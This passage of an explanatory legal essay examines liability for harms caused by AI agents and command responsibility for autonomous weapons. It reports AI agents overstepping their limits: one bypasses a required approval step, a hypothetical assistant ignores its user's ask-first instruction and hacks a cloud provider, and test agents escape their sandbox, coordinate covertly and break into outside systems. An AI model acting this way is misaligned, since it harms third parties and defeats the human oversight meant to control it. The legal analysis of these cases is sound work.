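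Some members of IMDA's group went further, suggesting that unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. This would make almost any harm foreseeable, and a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system it knew could invent such things. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, rather than negligence. OpenAI also won on other grounds, including its warnings to users and the lack of any recoverable loss.

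A claimant has to say what the defendant should have done differently. IMDA describes an agent that fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. The company had a safeguard, so a claimant would have to show that a reasonable company would have had a better one.

Causation is even harder to prove, because the cause might lie in the user's instruction, the code around the model or the model's training, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find what went wrong in a trained network. Others replied that courts have long dealt with difficult technical evidence. That is true, but an ordinary claimant may not be able to afford the experts.

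### Product liability

Product liability is strict, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. For an AI system, it is difficult to decide whether software counts as a product and when a bad decision amounts to a defect. A kettle that gives people electric shocks is plainly defective, but a model that completes ten thousand tasks and then does something harmful may fail no more often than any similar model. The claimant therefore has to show that people were entitled to expect better or that a safer design was possible.

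In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed several claims about the chatbot's design to proceed. As Mondaq points out, the judge did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. But the judge considered only whether the mother's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

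A jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his phone. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Awad's experiments suggested that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. This jury also put most of the blame on the human, but it still held the manufacturer liable.

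### Responsibility for someone else's acts

A claimant can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong by proving the wrong and its connection with the job, without proving that the employer was careless. A similar rule would greatly help the victims of AI agents. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical assistant that overhears its owner complaining about a colleague and attacks the colleague on Twitter with damaging lies, much as MJ Rathbun later attacked Shambaugh. The article suggests an employer's liability for employees' wrongs as a possible precedent.

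An employer's liability depends on a wrong by another person, but an AI agent is not a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the American law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that a company cannot claim its AI agent was on a "frolic" of its own, a defense that sometimes works for employers.

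Calling an AI agent a tool stops people from using it as an excuse, but it also closes off one way for victims to get compensation. People are not automatically liable for everything their tools do. If a well-maintained car's brakes fail without warning, the driver may not have been negligent. Under this view, a victim still has to prove that the agent's user was careless or that the product was defective.

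Knowledge and intention are a further problem, because the law has to attribute them to a human being or a company. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. To undo the trades, the exchange had to show that the other side had known of the mistake. Since programs had made the trades, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. He had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the price. The programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may do something that nobody who built it considered, so what its programmers had in mind is a much poorer guide.

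A company can also be another company's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which makes hiring software, acted as an agent of the employers that used the software and could be liable for discrimination. The alleged agent was Workday, not its software, so the court did not have to decide whether a program can do wrong.

### Contract

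A claimant in contract must prove that there was a binding agreement, that the other party broke it, and that the parties could reasonably have foreseen the loss. Contracts suit AI agents fairly well. American law can hold a user to an order that an agent placed without human review. The parties can also plan for mistakes, so a company whose staff review its agents' purchases only once a week could reserve the right to cancel any purchase within a week.

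But a contract normally binds only the people who made it. If an agent leaks someone's personal data, that person may never have heard of the agent, its user or its maker.

### A class booking that becomes a break-in

IMDA tests the law on such a case. Company Y offers the public an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings. Its terms state that the assistant may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice stores her phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and gives the assistant a secure link to it. With every new task, she instructs the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or with a high impact. Then the following happens:

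1. Alice asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class, for which booking opens at midnight.
2. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document.
3. The assistant's written reasoning describes breaking in as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult her. But it notes that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.
4. The assistant hacks into Z's servers, although Z has industry-standard security. The attack prolongs the outage and costs Z money.
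5. The assistant also exposes documents belonging to strangers, and some of them lose money to identity thieves.

Z and the strangers want compensation. Singapore's product liability rules are too narrow to help them, so their best hope against the people behind the assistant is a negligence claim.

| Defendant | The case against them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Should have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed its known weaknesses | Had no connection with Z, and could not plan for every use of a general-purpose model |
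| Company Y, which built and supplied the assistant | Should have tested it for illegal behaviour and provided better human oversight | Took reasonable care, and warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Should have supervised the assistant | Told it to ask first, and could not be expected to stay up watching it |

The claim against Y looks strongest. Y knew what the assistant was for and could have added an approval step enforced by the software, so that the assistant could not skip it by deciding that Alice was asleep. Y warned Alice about the risk, but the warning did not protect Z or the strangers.

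The developer had more control over the model's basic tendency to break rules, but knew less about how Y would use it. Alice has the best defence, because she gave a sensible instruction and, if the written reasoning is accurate, the assistant would probably have ignored a stricter one too. However, the experiments with planted hints showed that such reasoning does not always reflect why a model acted. A claim against the company that supplied the browser tool would be weaker than one against Y, because the tool worked correctly.

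Even a claimant who proves carelessness may still lose if the court finds no duty of care. If Y owes a duty to Z, which it has never dealt with, it may seem to owe one to everyone with a computer online, and courts avoid imposing duties that wide. Y could also argue that nobody could expect a class booking to turn into a cyberattack. That argument has weakened since IMDA published its paper in May 2026, because in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to complete a difficult task. A developer would now struggle to call that kind of behaviour unforeseeable, though an ordinary user like Alice might not know about it.

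IMDA's group also considered what would happen if everyone had taken reasonable care. Nobody would be liable in negligence, and the strangers would bear their own losses. A strict liability rule could prevent this by making one company pay first and letting it recover money from the others. Suppose the strangers lost $200,000 in total and the law required Y to pay it. If Y could prove that the developer's poor training was 60% to blame, it would recover $120,000. Otherwise, it would bear the full amount. The strangers would be compensated either way. Y built the system, so it is also better placed than the strangers to investigate the accident.

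Some members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a commentary by the chief technology officer of Singapore's GovTech agency, argues that the incentive to test properly would disappear. This does not follow, as an example shows. Suppose testing costs Y $50,000 a year and reduces the average damage its assistants cause from $200,000 to $80,000 a year. If Y pays for all the damage, testing saves it $70,000 a year, whether or not a court considers how careful it was.

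A better objection is that one agent's mistakes can spread through many systems, so a small company could face claims far larger than it could pay or insure against. The group discussed capping liability, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, or compensating only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has kept strict liability for products and made it easier to prove a claim. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless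 someone supplies it commercially.

Suppose an AI system controls a patient's insulin pump and gives a dangerous dose. The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But as Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design*, once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

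The directive also takes account of products that change after sale. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that a court may consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, in a software update under its control. But the manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence only under strict conditions, and makers of unpredictable AI systems are likely to rely on it.

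These rules would do little for the victims of Alice's assistant, even if they lived in the EU. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so it would not compensate someone for money stolen after a leak. Z could not claim, because only human beings can claim under it. The directive helps the patient with the pump much more than victims of the software agents that people now use to book, buy and write code.

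In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims based on fault by letting courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the latter half of 2025. Each country's own law still governs those claims.

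The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries were slow to write. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, while ten other countries had published drafts. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the government said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

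The UK is further behind. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and it expects to report in late 2027.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defence in civil cases. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

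If Alice's case came before a Californian court, Y could not avoid liability by saying that the assistant had acted on its own. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Those are the hardest points for a claimant, so AB 316 helps claimants less than it might seem to. Its main use may be to stop a careless company from arguing that the agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm.

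### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. Its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out and that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test.

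METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

Dickinson Wright's article says that agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and that reports describe attempts to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities. It began a broader review of its models' behavior, and paused training of its latest models after the cases involving US government sites became public.

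OpenAI has accepted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but not that this makes it liable. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, indicated that it would not take legal action. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead on 29 September. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

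LASST faces at least two difficulties. First, it relies on California's computer crime law, which requires a defendant to have gained access "knowingly", and OpenAI could say that it did not know where its agents were. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. But removing that defence does not prove what OpenAI knew. Second, AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and LASST says it knows of no agents that have hacked it. LASST argues that California's unfair competition law gives it the right to sue, but private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show that they lost money or property.

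State attorneys general can usually sue in the public interest without having suffered a loss. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to stop the company from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards.

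### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The intrusion also led to a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers. In September 2025, he had co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products.

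On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* has a misleading title, because the liability would fall on people and companies. The bill would extend parts of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups:

- **Operators** who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
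- **Developers** who fail to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of it.

Under the bill, developers could face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said that company heads could go to prison. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop hacking by companies' agents. The bill had not passed by early November.

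The rule for developers would deal with the difficulty that LASST faces, because prosecutors would not have to show that a company knew about a particular break-in. They would only have to show that it had reason to know what its agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions. A company that was testing its agents' hacking skills could hardly deny that it had reason to know. But Congress could not make the criminal provisions apply to what happened in July.

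The rule for operators is less clear because "recklessly" could describe the agent or the person. If it describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can consciously disregard a risk, which is the same problem that Hallevy's proposal to prosecute machines raises. It more likely describes the person. In *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, MeriTalk quotes Hawley as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, Alice would probably not be liable because she told the assistant to ask her first.

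### Contracts that pass liability to customers

AI companies can also shift liability to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright's article quotes a major provider's updated terms, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that under Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026, a company that builds a public chatbot on Claude may have to answer for its users' behaviour. The policy also requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing, which the customer must provide.

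Such terms do not stop outsiders from suing the provider. Suppose a dental practice uses an AI agent to manage appointments, and a fault in the model causes the agent to publish a patient's records. The patient sues the provider and wins $50,000. The words "solely responsible" are no defence because the patient never agreed to the provider's terms. But if the practice also promised to indemnify the provider (cover its losses from such claims), the provider can recover the $50,000 from the practice.

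This is reasonable when the customer controlled the risk, for example by giving the agent access to records it did not need. It is much harder to defend when the fault lay in the model's training, which a dentist cannot inspect or correct. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the consumer with the risk. Some laws, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, limit such disclaimers, but the group could not say where the limit should be for AI agents.

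### Attribution without personhood

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at a Stanford legal technology centre, propose attributing what an AI system does to people and companies without making the system a legal person. Mondaq's article quotes their principle: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They point out that courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to companies.

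They suggest that a court consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The example of Alice's assistant shows how the factors might apply.

| Factor | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|
| The gap between what a human directed and what the system did | Very large: she asked for a class and it broke into a server |
| Whether it persisted in its goal despite obstacles | Yes, it got around the outage |
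| Whether its design encouraged people to rely on it | Probably, since Y sold it as a personal assistant |
| How hard it is to explain its behaviour | Hard, although its written reasoning offers an explanation |
| Whether it worked in a risky setting or with vulnerable people | Not obviously, though it had her card details |

A court could well conclude that the break-in was intentional, which would help claimants under laws that require intent. But the factors are less useful for deciding whose intention it was. Alice had tried to prevent such actions, and Y and the developer had presumably not wanted them either. The gap between instruction and action supports treating the assistant's conduct as intentional, but it is also the best evidence that no human intended it. Attributing the intention to a company might be an acceptable way to compensate Z, but it would be a poor reason to imprison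 one of its managers.

### Five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, starts from the people. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises his proposal to look for human choices in five layers:

1. The objective that the developers gave the system.
2. Its training and alignment, including the choice of data.
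3. Its deployment, including its permissions and safeguards.
4. The user's instructions.
5. Care after deployment, such as monitoring and fixing failures.

At each layer, Hilbert would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. In Alice's case, the questions would include whether the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, and why Y had let the model act without an approval it could not bypass. If Y had seen earlier break-ins in its logs and done nothing, that would count heavily against Y at the fifth layer.

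This is more useful than the five factors for finding the right defendant, though it is closer to a checklist for existing law than to a new rule. Hilbert recognises that claimants may be unable to separate the companies' contributions or obtain the evidence, that systems change over time, and that courts are slow. As one remedy, he suggests making companies prove that they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs. Another model is the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one responsible party may have to pay the whole bill if nobody can divide the harm. Z would then not have to work out each company's share of the blame, but this would not help if every choice had been reasonable.

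### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Drawing on medieval English animal law, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would classify AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them (*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Harvard Magazine).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
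| **Higher risk** | "Pit bull": a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Under Weinstock's proposal, owners would be responsible for AI agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls, with closer regulation of the pit bulls. Foxes would be largely tolerated, while regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, which would serve much the same purpose as a register of operators.

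The categories can be hard to apply. Harvard Magazine presents the July intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI identified them as its own within five days of the disclosure. Alice's assistant would probably have been classified as a Pomeranian until it broke into a server, so regulators would need to classify agents by what they can do rather than by the tasks they are sold for.

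For wolves that nobody can trace to an owner, Weinstock suggests treating the AI somewhat like a corporation, which brings back the problem of a defendant without enough money. He also suggests industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds. Hilbert cites a precedent, the American vaccine injury programme, which can pay people through settlements without finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A fund of this kind could compensate the strangers whose data leaked even if Alice, Y and the developer had all been careful, and a levy on the companies that profit from AI agents could pay for it.

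## Responsibility in military chains of command

A compensation fund could also pay the relatives of people an autonomous weapon killed by mistake, but someone would still have to answer for whether the attack met the conditions under which killing in war is lawful. Armed forces have more elaborate rules than most organisations for deciding who that is.

A military commander can delegate a task, and with it the authority to open fire, but still answers for how subordinates carry it out. Rules of engagement specify who may approve a strike, and the required rank usually rises with the expected harm to civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American planners needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's personal approval for air strikes likely to kill about thirty or more civilians.

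Subordinates can also stop an unlawful attack by refusing to carry it out. They have a reason to refuse, because under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), soldiers cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as a defence. A weapon has no such check unless somebody has built one into it.

### Command responsibility

A superior who orders a war crime is guilty of it. Command responsibility covers superiors who gave no such order but let their subordinates commit crimes. Article 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to make sure their troops know the rules, to prevent and report breaches, and to discipline or prosecute offenders where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who knew about it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not do everything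 feasible to prevent or punish it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this a basis for criminal conviction. To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove that:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the ICC can try, such as a war crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.
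4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

A commander who never asked for information can be held responsible under the "should have known" standard, whereas Article 86 concerns information the commander already had. Civilian superiors have more protection because prosecutors must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear warnings.

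Courts must judge what a commander could realistically have done. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members of the ICC, though American military law has long recognised a version of command responsibility.

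### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

An autonomous weapon fits the requirement of effective control well in one respect. A commander can limit where it operates, for how long and against what, and may be able to switch it off, which is more direct control than anyone has over a soldier. But courts understand effective control as the practical ability to prevent *or punish* crimes, and "forces" in the statute refers to people.

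The requirement that a subordinate commit a crime is a bigger obstacle. War crimes need a guilty mind, and no court has found one in a machine. If a weapon killed surrendering soldiers, as in Sparrow's 2007 example, there might be no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. Human Rights Watch made this a central argument of its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Command responsibility still applies when a person commits the crime. An operator who deliberately sends the weapon against a village has committed a crime, and a commander who tolerated this could be guilty under Article 28. If the operator made an honest mistake, the commander cannot be guilty under that article either.

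The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what it will hit, because it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target. The commander may still know a good deal about the weapon in general. Test results, earlier accidents and the maker's warnings are often better evidence of how it will behave than a disciplinary record is of how a soldier will behave, because copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way. But a commander who knows that a weapon hits the wrong vehicle in two attacks out of a hundred knows about likely accidents, and the test in Article 28 is whether the commander knew about crimes.

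A commander can try to prevent another failure by grounding the weapon or restricting it to areas without civilians. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, and the commander has a case to refer to a prosecutor only if a person is under suspicion.

Command responsibility mostly fails for autonomous weapons, but commanders can still answer directly for attacks they launch. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, because a human always makes the decision to launch. On this view, the weapon is a means of attack, like a missile, and the commander is the attacker. A commander who launched a weapon knowing it could not tell soldiers from civilians would be making an indiscriminate attack.

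This is a better starting point than treating the weapon as a soldier who committed a crime, but it leaves a gap when the commander is careless. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who thought a mistake was possible but unlikely would probably not meet that standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A careless commander who is not guilty of a war crime may still be held accountable under national military law, through charges such as dereliction of duty.

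### One strike from suggestion to release

Suppose an army uses software to find rocket launchers and sends a small flying munition to destroy them. Once launched, the munition searches a two-kilometre square and attacks whichever vehicle best matches its target description. It hits a water lorry with pipes on its roof and kills four civilians.

| Time | Who acts | What they could know | What they answer for |
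|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | The official who approved the weapon | Its test results, including any failures with similar vehicles | Whether it was fit for this use |
| 09:00 | The software suggests a target with a score of 87% | (Nobody answers as the software) | Its developers answer for known faults and honest documentation |
| 09:01 | An analyst | Ninety seconds of drone video and the score, but not what produced the score | Checking the suggestion and reporting doubts |
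| 09:03 | A legal adviser | A map and an estimate of civilians nearby, based on images three hours old | The quality of the advice |
| 09:05 | The commander approves the strike | A short summary, the advice, and the weapon's record if anyone has passed it on | The decision to attack, and the limits on area and time |
| 09:07 | The operator launches the munition | The approved square and the settings | Following the approval, and stopping if something looks wrong |
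| 09:07–09:15 | The munition searches and selects a vehicle | Jamming has cut the video link, so nobody can see its choice | The commander answers for having accepted this risk |
| Afterwards | The commander and investigators | The wreckage, the logs and witnesses' accounts | Reporting the deaths and preventing a repetition |

Nobody in this example wanted to kill civilians, and the analyst and the operator may have done their jobs well. The commander's responsibility depends on what happened earlier. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If two earlier munitions had also hit water lorries and the commander had read the reports, launching a third without changing the settings would be hard to defend. If the reports never reached her, investigators should ask who held them back and why she had not asked for them.

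A commander may also answer for the speed of the process. Suppose an analyst has a ten-hour shift to check 100 targets suggested by software, or six minutes for each. If ten are wrong and the analyst catches seven, three wrong targets go forward. Now suppose the commander asks for 1,000 suggestions a shift. The software is just as accurate, so 100 are wrong, but the analyst has 36 seconds for each and catches only 30. Seventy wrong targets go forward, although a person approved every one. The analyst can hardly answer for that increase, but the commander can, because she set the pace and knew how much time it allowed for each check.

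### What is known about human review

A British inquiry found similar problems long before current AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board of inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could learn less from other units. The Tornado's identification system had probably failed too. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory board reported that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and recommended giving them more control.

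The crew made the final decision, so they were "in the loop" by any definition. But the people who wrote the training programme and sent the battery to war without its equipment had decided how much the crew could know. An inquiry that looked only at the crew would have missed those people. Elish makes a similar complaint about accident reports.

The best-known recent allegations are about Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man. The officers said a sample check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military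 denied using AI to identify militants, described its systems as tools for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against the approval records because those are secret.

American officers have been more open about using AI to find targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions at every step, but this does not show how long the checks took or how often they changed anything.

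In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, mentions the strike but does not attribute the choice of target to an AI system. Whether or not an AI system was involved, investigators would need the same records of who proposed the building, how old the information was, and what each reviewer saw.

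### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

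The directive does not require a person to approve every target. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations weapons talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot. The commander exercises judgement earlier, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic.

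Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that commanders and operators must use the weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. Investigators can therefore identify both the officials who approved a weapon and the people who used it. But DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so the public cannot tell whether these reviews ever block a weapon.

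On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued an updated directive.

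NDTV reports that the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected move from present systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future war may require completely autonomous systems, which raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. The change would matter for responsibility because the human, instead of deciding to make an attack, would have to notice a mistake and intervene in time.

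The rules also tend to treat a weapon as a separate object. The software that began the lorry strike only made a suggestion, so the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes it. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues for treating the whole sequence from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would be sensible if the review covered how much time each person had, because a suggestion that nobody can properly check may determine the outcome almost as much as an autonomous weapon does.

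New commands may also change who answers for these systems. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command is still a concept and that officials are working on a path to establish it by October 2027. A single senior officer for autonomous warfare could collect failure reports from every unit. But if that officer supplied the weapons and regional commanders used them, they could blame each other for a bad strike unless the rules specified who had to act on a warning.

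### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" agenda. In one, he told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for either use, but that a contractor could not decide what the military might lawfully do.

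The deadline passed on 27 February without agreement. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with firms under the influence of foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. But by 1 October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

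The Pentagon has a good accountability argument for deciding how to use the AI systems it buys. Officers answer to elected politicians and military courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. A general who planned an operation around a tool also would not want its maker to withdraw it halfway through. But a general cannot inspect a trained model and may have to rely on what the maker says about its reliability. A buyer that insists on being allowed any lawful use is also responsible for finding out which uses are lawful.

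If a commander used the model in an autonomous weapon and it killed civilians, prosecutors could cite Amodei's warning as evidence that she should have foreseen the deaths. The warning would not prove a war crime, but she would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

### The Political Declaration

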